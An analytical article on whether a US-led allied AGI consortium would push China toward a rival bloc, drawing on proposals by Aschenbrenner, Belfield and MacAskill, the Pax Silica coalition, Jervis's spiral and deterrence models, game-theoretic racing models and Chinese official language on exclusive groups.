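# Whether an Allied AGI Consortium Would Provoke a Rival Chinese-Led Bloc

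## What an allied AGI project would be, and who proposes one

An allied AGI consortium is a proposed project in which the United States and other democracies, without China as a founding member, would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as people can. No such consortium exists as of December 2026. People who have argued for one since 2024 mostly expect AGI to bring enormous military and economic power, and would rather a group of democracies held that power than the Chinese Communist Party.

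The worry is that Beijing would respond by forming its own bloc. A bloc is a group of states that cooperate with each other and limit their cooperation with a rival group, and a counter-bloc is one formed in response to another. The case for a consortium rests mostly on its lead. Advocates want it to be far enough ahead of any competitor that it can slow down and check whether its systems are safe. If the project pushes China to move faster and pool chips, money and researchers with other states, it will lose some of that lead, which weakens the case for having it. If China would race just as hard anyway, this is a weak objection to the consortium.

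A "consortium" here is an alliance whose members would put money, chips and staff into one development effort and have some say over the result. How much say they would have is one of the main differences between the proposals.

### The entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to Kannegieter (2024), Aschenbrenner thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. The essay's chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues for a coalition, starting from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the Gulf War.

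Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on the size of the lead. With a two-month lead, he writes, the leader would have no margin and would rush through the period when AI systems themselves speed up AI research. With a two-year lead, it could spend some of that time on safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because any government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it also sees how much it could gain by breaking out first. He sees an alliance of democracies with a healthy lead as the remaining option. The United States would then enforce safety norms on everyone else, roughly as it did with nuclear technology, when it offered help with peaceful uses in exchange for nonproliferation.

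Aschenbrenner expects China to compete for AGI. He thinks it could build power plants for data centers faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms from poorly secured American labs. On this view, a Chinese rival would emerge with or without the alliance. But he offers this as a planning assumption and gives little evidence that China's effort would be the same whatever the democracies did.

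Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the strategy its usual name, "entente", in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to a widening group of countries that support it. Eventually the holdouts would be isolated and better off accepting the same offer. Amodei left open whether the coalition would run one joint project or only coordinate among companies and governments, so the essay describes a strategy that a consortium could serve but doesn't say how to design one.

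The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the idea the same month. He argued that winning an arms race helps only if the winner can control the weapon, and that nobody has a convincing plan for controlling machines much smarter than people, so a race to build them would be suicidal for the democracies even if they finished first. He pointed out that regulators demand quantitative risk bounds for airplanes and nuclear reactors. He proposed that the United States and China, each out of self-interest, impose safety standards that would let their own companies build only AI they had shown they could control.

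Supporters of the entente have two replies. Aschenbrenner argues that control is a problem that takes time to solve, and that a lead would provide that time. The other reply is that permanent dictatorship may be a likelier disaster than loss of control. The risk of such a dictatorship depends on the chance that people keep control of AGI at all and the chance that, if they do, a dictator ends up holding it. Supporters and critics could agree that the second chance is high, but they mainly disagree about the first. Who gets to AGI first matters a great deal if control will probably succeed. If control will probably fail no matter who builds AGI, then keeping it from a dictator is a small gain, and the main effect of a Chinese bloc would be to make everyone hurry.

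The critique *Against Aschenbrenner* raises a separate objection. It holds that describing AGI as a struggle for national survival is performative, meaning that the description influences the people who hear it and so helps bring about the dangerous world it is supposed only to describe.

### From a national project to an allied one

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that Congress establish and fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to and acquire an AGI capability. Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defense procurement. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that it was critical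 for the United States to be the "first mover" and that the work would run through contracts with industry, as the Apollo program had. Asked about loss of control, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the US government have the capability than China's.

The recommended national program gave allies no part in running it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes including them in a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership". The proposal appears in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), a paper posted publicly in July 2025. The partners would be liberal democracies such as the UK, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. They would pool money for very large computing clusters and train frontier models (the most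 capable models of their day) on the path to AGI.

People often call this kind of project a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading, because CERN's work has little military use and AGI would have a lot, and concludes that a joint project with China is "neither feasible nor desirable". The better model is the F-35 fighter program. The United States leads that program, a private contractor builds the aircraft, and allies pay in at different tiers, which determine how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. In an AGI project on this model, the US government would make the final decisions, and allies could object or leave.

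Belfield also gives the most developed argument that including allies would make a rival less afraid. A rival that fears a surprise attack with advanced AI has less to fear from a project with many partners, because one leader could hardly persuade all of them in secret. A joint project must also tell its members when a training run will start and what the safety tests found, and it could share some of that information with the rival. Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones for being non-adversarial and peaceful, but below both for feasibility.

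These ranks are one researcher's judgment. They compare the allied project with other Western projects to build AGI, and don't show whether China would feel safer with the partnership than with no government project at all. Belfield also assumes that the adversary cannot win the race, and so must accept American hegemony, reach an agreement, or threaten escalation through anything from sanctions and cyberattacks to strikes. Belfield doesn't list building a rival coalition as an option. The order of the plan's five phases might not reassure Beijing either, because chipmakers would sell their best AI chips preferentially, or eventually exclusively, to the partnership in the fourth phase, and agreements with adversaries would come only in the fifth.

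### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill has written the most concrete plan, which includes a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite organization that the United States and its partners set up in 1964, with votes in proportion to investment. MacAskill holds the overall view tentatively and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

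"Intelsat for AGI" proposes nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out as a founder to improve the odds that China will join later. China is not a founder because MacAskill presumes that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. The draft treaty invites China, the European Union and "Chinese Taipei" to join as ordinary members.

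The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be for all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, though only countries could vote. Ordinary decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which values the developers train into the AI and when to deploy a model or release its weights (the trained parameters needed to run it).

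Company-held shares carry no vote, and the draft doesn't specify how to count them. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight partners together would have 67%, just enough for a major decision. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, more than two thirds by itself. The founders' rule would then be the only formal voting check on it. MacAskill also proposes physical checks: half of the data centers would be outside the United States, each founder's leadership could shut them all down, and the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights.

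China would have a weak position under these rules. It could buy at most the 23% on sale and would get a small slice of the 10% reserve, but blocking a major decision takes more than a third of the votes. It also could not count toward the founders' rule.

The project is also meant to be a monopoly, at least for a while. Members would agree not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in training) without the organization's permission. That is about 50 times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. States that don't join but keep to the same limit would be "in good standing" and receive a fraction of the profits, paid access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI-related products, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. States that break the limit would lose all of these benefits. A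 US-led supermajority would decide whether a state is in good standing, because that counts as a major decision.

This penalty could apply to most products. MacAskill defines AGI as a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and once such systems exist, most products could be "AI-related". MacAskill also suggests that countries in the chip supply chain might promise not to supply states that are not in good standing, and names China and Russia as possible cases. Beijing would then have to either give up frontier AI in return for benefits and promises from an organization that Washington dominates, or face something close to an embargo. The benefits are meant to discourage outsiders from stealing model weights, racing or engaging in brinkmanship, but whether they would be enough depends on how far Beijing trusts the promises.

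Forethought acknowledges that the plan is less likely than a global project led by the United Nations to include China, "which could lead to racing or conflict". MacAskill still prefers it because he considers it more feasible and thinks it would require fewer concessions to authoritarian governments. The plan also calls for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI sooner. MacAskill accepts this in exchange for a developer that can stop and start development.

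### Pax Silica, the nearest real thing

Governments have taken up little of this. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts as of May 2026, found no coordinated democratic coalition and no merger of the AI labs, and noted that US export controls had loosened. However, the US does lead Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers.

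The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the founding declaration, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by March, when the Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost* (2026) reported that Sweden had become the first EU country to sign. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on June 25. Germany, the Netherlands and several Latin American states also joined that week. Pax Silica's members include Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan, so it is not limited to democracies.

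Thirty-five countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement that June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This approach is nearly the opposite of MacAskill's treaty, whose central rule is a limit on training.

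The San Francisco Declaration of November 15, 2026 goes further on security. Its ten signatories were the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technology and infrastructure to protect. The technology includes software, materials and manufacturing know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state an advantage, and the infrastructure includes ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of their national rules and proposed five working groups.

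The commitments are still limited. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. According to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026), the Commission described the original Pax Silica declaration as a political statement without legal force. The State Department announced in March that it planned to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full sum would be about a thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Belfield expects a leading AI cluster to need by 2030.

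Money is the smaller part of the difference between Pax Silica and a joint AGI project. Pax Silica's members train no model together. American companies go on building frontier AI separately and in competition with each other, and their partners' governments get no vote on what those companies train or release. No member has given up the right to train its own models. Outsiders face no automatic penalty either: a country that stays out, or that trains a frontier model of its own, loses nothing under the declarations themselves. A consortium on MacAskill's lines would change every one of these points. (The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai in July 2026, doesn't train frontier models jointly either.)

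So China has much less reason to build a bloc against Pax Silica than it would have against a consortium. If Beijing stays calm about Pax Silica, that would be weak evidence that it would stay calm about a consortium. A strong reaction would be better evidence of how it would respond, because Pax Silica is such a loose arrangement. The text signed in San Francisco did not name China, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads the initiative, told the Washington Examiner that it was "not a containment strategy but a construction strategy". But in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of an effort to win an AI race, accused "our opponents" of turning supply chains into weapons, and set the goal of making American-led systems the global default.

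## Two models of how a rival responds: spiral and deterrence

In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether a nation with no plans for aggression had any cause to fear the treaty that created NATO. Acheson agreed that it had none, and said anyone who objected should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) uses the exchange to illustrate a common mistake. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful assumes that its rival knows this too. So when the rival objects or arms itself, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack.

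### The security dilemma

John Herz named the underlying problem, the security dilemma, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). States with no higher authority to protect them have to worry about attack, so they gather power for their own safety. This makes other states less safe, and they prepare for the worst in turn. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. Alliances can have the same effect as weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* lists new alliances among the steps that make other states feel less secure and respond in kind.

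Jervis thinks the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose if it held back and its rival didn't. A state can wait and see only if it could survive being cheated. Otherwise, it has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. He cites the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash program thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead and supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. If Beijing agrees with Aschenbrenner about how decisive a lead in superintelligence would be, it has very little margin for falling behind.

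### What the two models assume

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* described two ways a policy meant to improve a rival's behavior can make it worse. A 2017 MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarizes them.

In the spiral model, a government punishes its rival. The rival becomes angry or frightened, and expands its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The government decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more. This model fits a rival that mostly wants to keep what it has. In the deterrence model, the government makes a concession. The rival concludes that its threats worked, demands more, and may not believe the government's later warnings, even when they are serious. This model fits a rival whose aims go well beyond what it admits.

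The spiral model predicts that Beijing would see an allied AGI consortium as a bid to dominate it. Beijing would put more money and chips into its own effort and look for partners to share the burden. The democracies would then take the Chinese bloc as proof that they were right to exclude China, and would tighten their restrictions. The deterrence model predicts that Beijing would race for AGI and gather partners anyway, because it wants what AGI would bring. If the consortium had a clear lead, Beijing might settle for less, but if the allies dropped the project for fear of its reaction, Beijing would learn that pressure works.

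Jervis regarded both mistakes as real. British leaders in the 1930s believed that needless hostility had helped cause the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. That policy would have suited a Germany content with its position, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe".

The handout suggests four questions for choosing between the models: whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether the things it wants would add to its power. For China and AGI, the last two have fairly clear answers, and both favor firmness. China is strong, and strong states are more likely to think their threats worked when someone concedes to them. Chips and model weights would help China build more AI, so conceding them would make it stronger. Most of the disagreement is about Beijing's aims and whether it has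 a fair complaint if democracies build AGI without it.

One of the handout's explanations for spirals is that governments often threaten others in the belief that threatened states "bandwagon", meaning that they join the stronger side, when they are more likely to "balance" against it. Amodei expects his entente strategy to end with isolated holdouts accepting the coalition's offer, which would be bandwagoning. He could be right about many smaller states and wrong about China, in which case China would have fewer partners for its bloc but just as much reason to want one.

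According to the political science site Good Authority, most scholars accept both models as explanations of war, but the literature gives little guidance on when each is likely to dominate. Another set of course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare separates spirals driven by misperception from those driven by security competition. Better communication might help if Beijing misread a harmless consortium, but not if a consortium with AGI really could disarm China, because Beijing's fear would then be accurate.

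### Whether AGI favors attack

Jervis argues that a security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and preparations for defense look the same as preparations for attack. Peaceful states then behave like aggressors, because attack is the best protection. No historical case fits this fully, though he thinks Europe before 1914 came close. The dilemma is milder if defending is easier, since a buildup then adds more to one side's security than it takes from the other's. If defensive preparations also look different from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognize each other, and an aggressor gives warning when it buys offensive weapons.

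James Fearon disputes the assumption, made by most advocates of a consortium, that AGI favors attack. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with a large AGI lead could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block its retaliation. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or smuggle weapons into cities. A country that can still destroy some of the attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade. Jervis similarly argued that although nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, each side's ability to retaliate has much the same effect as a defensive advantage.

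If Fearon is right, China has less to fear from a consortium than its advocates' writing suggests. But Beijing would act on what it believed, and those advocates are among the people telling it that AGI would be decisive. Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, even if a disarming first strike is technically infeasible.

Outsiders would also struggle to tell a defensive AGI project from an offensive one. The same system could find and fix weaknesses in its owners' networks, or find and exploit weaknesses in China's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Although China could probably see the data centers from space, it could not see how the members planned to use the finished system.

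The advocates' assumptions therefore put AGI close to Jervis's most dangerous case, and he gives a reason to expect blocs in that case. States that expect wars to be short have to recruit allies in advance. At the start of the Franco-Prussian War, Napoleon III wrongly thought he had time to bring in Austria. Other governments responded by seeking semi-permanent allies in peacetime, which tends to split the world into two camps. If Beijing thinks a few months around the arrival of AGI will settle the balance of power, it has a similar reason to recruit partners early. A purely national American project could give it that reason too.

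Jervis also offers some support for Belfield's view that a project with many partners is less threatening. He says fear holds coalitions together better than the hope of gain, because members expect to quarrel over anything they conquer. Most major campaigns of expansion came from one dominant state, such as Napoleon's France. But he was describing coalitions of relative equals. The United States would hold a majority stake in MacAskill's project, so Beijing might reasonably see it as an American project with junior partners.

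### When provocation would change Beijing's choice

A simple game shows how much the two models depend on what Beijing wants and expects. Suppose Beijing and Washington each choose whether to race for AGI or go slowly enough to check that the technology is safe. As an illustration, let Beijing value the outcomes at 4 if both go slowly, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only Washington races.

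Let p be Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back. Holding back then gives Beijing an average payoff of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3. If Beijing put the chance at 60%, it would race, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

Now suppose a consortium makes it worse to be left behind, perhaps because its members would stop trading in AI-related products with outsiders. If holding back alone has a payoff of −4, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%. If Beijing put the chance of American restraint at 75%, it would hold back without the consortium but race with it. In this example, harsher treatment of outsiders changes Beijing's choice only if its estimate lies between 67% and 86%. Below that range it would race either way, and above it Beijing would hold back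 either way.

The consortium would probably change that estimate too. A public project to build AGI suggests that the United States is not holding back. But the openness Belfield expects from an allied project could make Beijing's estimate higher than a secret national project would.

If racing alone pays 5, Beijing should race whatever it believes, because 2 + 3p is greater than 4p for every possible p. Neither provocation nor reassurance would then change its choice. A payoff of 5 could reflect fear rather than greed, since a frightened government might want sole possession of AGI because it doesn't trust the next American president.

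Firmness works only if racing against a strong opponent is worse for Beijing than holding back. Suppose racing alone still pays 5, but racing against a powerful consortium pays −1 and holding back alone pays 0. If p is the chance Beijing assigns to American restraint, racing has an average payoff of 6p − 1, so Beijing holds back only if p is one half or less. Game theorists call this Chicken. As in the deterrence model, Beijing now has more reason to race when it expects American restraint and less when it expects American determination.

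| What changes | Both hold back | Beijing races alone | Both race | Beijing holds back alone | Beijing holds back if it puts the chance of US restraint at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 or more |
| Being left behind gets worse | 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 6/7 or more |
| Racing alone pays more | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | never |
| Racing alone pays more, and a mutual race is worse than giving way | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 or less |

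### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence resembles the starting case. It calls the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The paper grants two assumptions behind the case for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because rivals would have reason to attack the project. The paper also warns that if the makers lost control of a system that could defeat the great powers' armies, the result would be a catastrophe, while keeping control would give a few people the means to overthrow their own democracy.

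In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. (The printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They expect it to be feasible because a state that raced would need huge data centers, which other states could observe and distinguish from most civilian AI. Verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. They don't think promises alone would be enough, because no realistic commitment would matter more to a state than its survival.

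Their paper also shows why a cautious government might race. Suppose the government sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build. If the allies announced a consortium, Beijing would put the chance of its rival building superintelligence far above 20%.

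*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives the conditions under which racing is always best. In its model, one of two countries is certain to get AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of A and the loser receives B. If either country accelerates, the added risk of disaster lowers both countries' payoffs by c. The countries have equal chances of winning if they choose the same speed. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than one half.

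Accelerating against a slow rival therefore raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, the outcomes in which both hold back and both accelerate are each stable, and the problem is to agree on holding back. Given these payoffs, a country should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

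In this model, a consortium could do more harm than in the simple game above. In that game, making it worse to be left behind raised the trust threshold but could never push it past 100%. The RAND model has a loser even if both countries hold back, so a worse outcome for the loser makes winning more attractive in every case. If A = 12, B = 4, x = 0.25 and c = 2.5, the gain from accelerating is 2 and the trust threshold is 80%. If exclusion from the consortium's benefits cut B to 1, the gain would be 2.75, which is more than c, and Beijing would race whatever it expected the United States to do.

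The effect also works in reverse. The offers to non-members in Intelsat for AGI would raise B if Beijing believed them. If a consortium were so far ahead that racing hardly improved Beijing's chances, the gain from racing would be close to zero. The RAND study, which treats the two countries as equals, doesn't cover this case, but supporters of a large allied lead are hoping for roughly this outcome.

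In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier if careful development benefits a country more in the meantime than accelerating alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, it is also easier if AGI still seems distant, because a country that cheats then has more to lose from retaliation in later rounds. MacAskill's consortium would bring AGI sooner, leaving less time for the threat of retaliation to deter cheating. Retaliation also requires each side to detect cheating, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification as much as Katzke and Futerman do.

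The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that governments could cooperate if they believed racing was dangerous enough and were able to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is that dangerous, while the RAND study leaves open how dangerous it is. But the RAND model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If Beijing thought loss of control was unlikely, it might race while Washington was still trying to win its trust. Beijing would also be right to distrust Washington if Washington thought loss of control was unlikely.

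### Reassurance that costs something

If enough trust would lead Beijing to hold back, the consortium's members have good reason to try to earn it. Promises would do little to build that trust, because a coalition that wanted to dominate China would make the same ones. The political scientist Andrew Kydd's solution is costly reassurance, which means making a gesture that a peaceful state would be willing to make but an aggressive one would hesitate over. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose arms agreements and troop cuts in the late 1980s gave up real Soviet advantages and helped persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

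For a consortium, this would mean giving up something that would help it dominate others. It might let Chinese inspectors monitor its largest training runs, or give outsiders a way to shut down its data centers. Jervis recalls that in the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Similarly, the consortium's members could accept steps China takes to protect its own nuclear forces from AI-assisted attack.

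But such gestures can endanger the state that makes them. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive arms differ and neither has the advantage. AGI as the consortium's advocates describe it meets neither condition. If the consortium paused long enough to convince Beijing, it might lose its lead. Jervis suggests breaking a large exchange into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other is cooperating and loses little if it isn't. The two sides could swap safety results and notice of training runs for some time before either had to pause.

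In a 1992 article in *World Politics*, Charles Glaser, another political scientist, criticized the habit of sorting all rivals into two types and argued that a state can be both insecure and greedy. Threats would frighten such a state, and concessions might tempt it. If China is like this, a sensible consortium would try to reassure Beijing about its survival while making clear that it would resist Chinese expansion. AGI makes this difficult because the same system could be used for both defense and conquest.

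### Sabotage instead of a bloc

Beijing might also respond by attacking the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any rival that came close to a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centers. They expect this threat to deter bids for monopoly, and call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

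Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about an American project. If China could steal the research, it could keep pace, and if it couldn't, it would have more reason to attack. They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war: China doesn't understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race. A counter-bloc makes most sense in the last case, because pooling chips and money is worthwhile only if Beijing thinks it can catch up. A bigger allied lead might therefore discourage a Chinese bloc, but it could do so partly by making sabotage look like the better option.

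The consortium's design would affect how a rival responds. Placing data centers outside the United States, as MacAskill proposes, would make the project harder to destroy in one attack. Bombing sites in several countries would also bring more states into a war. But theft would probably be easier, because there would be more places to steal from.

The main reply to the sabotage thesis is Fearon's argument that a country falling behind in AGI doesn't need to risk a war to stop the leader if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against attacking, but as Mueller's chapter suggests, it would restrain Beijing only if Beijing believed it. Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protecting the facilities, threatening retaliation and offering benefits that make peace more attractive. Threats would be least useful against covert sabotage, because the victim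 might not be able to prove who did it.

### Evidence that would separate the models

If China sped up its AGI work after a consortium was announced, this would prove little, since both models allow for a Chinese AGI effort. How that effort changed with allied policy would be more informative. Under the spiral model, Chinese spending and coalition-building should rise after new restrictions, especially in the areas they affect. Under the deterrence model, much of this activity should have begun before the restrictions and should continue when the allies do nothing.

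Concessions may test the two models better than pressure does. When restrictions ease, a fearful government should act with less urgency, and an ambitious one should ask for more. The loosening of American export controls that Dubach noted in 2026 is one chance to look for this difference. A lack of response would still be hard to interpret, because a government that already expects hostility may see a concession as a trick or assume that the next administration will reverse it.

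Beijing's reaction to the details of a consortium would also help show which model fits. If fear drives its response, it should care about inspections and whether outsiders could block the project's decisions. It should also be more willing to accept limits on its own training if it can check that the members are observing theirs. If ambition drives its response, it should care mainly about how far ahead the consortium is, and should refuse such limits even with good verification. Internal Chinese assessments would be better evidence than public statements, since the government would say it felt threatened in either case.

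Governments often infer a rival's intentions from the size of its buildup, and they are often wrong. In January 1939 Neville Chamberlain asked why Germany wanted more arms when it was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and his suspicion was correct. But at the London naval conference in 1930, a Japanese spokesman had applied similar reasoning to the United States, which wanted to limit Japan to 60% of American heavy cruiser strength when Japan asked for 70%. He said the lower ratio would make an American attack possible, so insisting on it suggested that Washington wanted to keep that option. Beijing could reason the same way about a consortium that insisted on a two-year lead.

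## China's official position on exclusive technology groups

China's government has opposed exclusive AI groups in writing since October 2023. These statements are weak evidence of how threatened Beijing feels, but they may be better evidence of how it would respond, since a government that has condemned blocs for years would find it awkward to set one up.

### Where the phrases come from

Most of the vocabulary predates the dispute over AI. Xi Jinping, China's president, condemned "small circles" at the World Economic Forum in January 2021. Bloomberg's *China President Xi Jinping says world must abandon 'outdated Cold-War mentality'* (2021) noted that this was his first address to the forum's audience after Joe Biden took office. *Xi urges unity on virus fight, climate* (An, 2021) reported the official wording, in which Xi listed small circles together with decoupling, supply disruption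 and sanctions, so the term covered economic groups as well as military ones.

The state-run newspaper Global Times followed the speech with *Doubtful US will embrace real multilateralism* (2021). In Chinese official usage, "real" or "true" multilateralism means that all countries decide together, with the United Nations at the center. This definition lets Chinese officials deny that a coalition of American allies is truly multilateral, even though it is multilateral in the ordinary sense.

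"Small yard, high fence" began as an American phrase for restricting only a few critical technologies but guarding those strictly. *Editor's note for Wednesday, January 19, 2022* (Goldkorn, 2022) quotes the Chinese magazine Caixin, which described the approach as more precise than Donald Trump's "scorched-earth tactics" against Chinese tech companies. Xi turned the phrase into an accusation at the World Economic Forum in January 2022. The official English translation replaced "small" with "exclusive", giving "exclusive yards with high walls". Goldkorn took Xi to mean groups such as AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the UK and the United States.

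The Chinese usage behind the phrase "Cold War mentality" has changed over time. According to the Wilson Center's *There Never Was a Cold War China*, the term "Cold War" hardly appeared in Chinese media under Mao, when the Communist Party described China as part of a socialist world economy stretching from Shanghai to Berlin. Ishii (2006), in *The Progress of Cold War Studies in China*, found that a standard Chinese dictionary defined the Cold War in 1977 as actions by an American-led imperialist group against the socialist states. By 2002 the definition was international hostilities short of war. From about 2000, according to Responsible Statecraft (2020), Chinese articles used Cold War language to criticize other countries' approach to China as needlessly hostile. They usually criticized the United States, but also Japan, South Korea and India.

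"Indivisible security" goes back to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and most European states recognized the indivisibility of security in Europe. Chinese officials use the idea to argue that no country should make itself safer at the expense of others. The argument resembles Jervis's security dilemma, except that Chinese officials blame particular countries for seeking "absolute security".

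### The language in the AI documents

China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain. Xi Jinping announced the initiative at a forum for the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program, and China's UN ambassador sent it to the secretary-general within a week (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023).

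The words "to obstruct" leave room for a group with limited membership, as long as it doesn't hold others back. If a few friendly states trained a model together and left everyone else alone, China could say that they had done nothing wrong, and it could say the same about a project of its own. MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would hold others back, because it would cut trade in AI-related products with states that trained models above its limit. The Initiative also gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system, which is hard to reconcile with any limit that a US-led organization could waive for itself.

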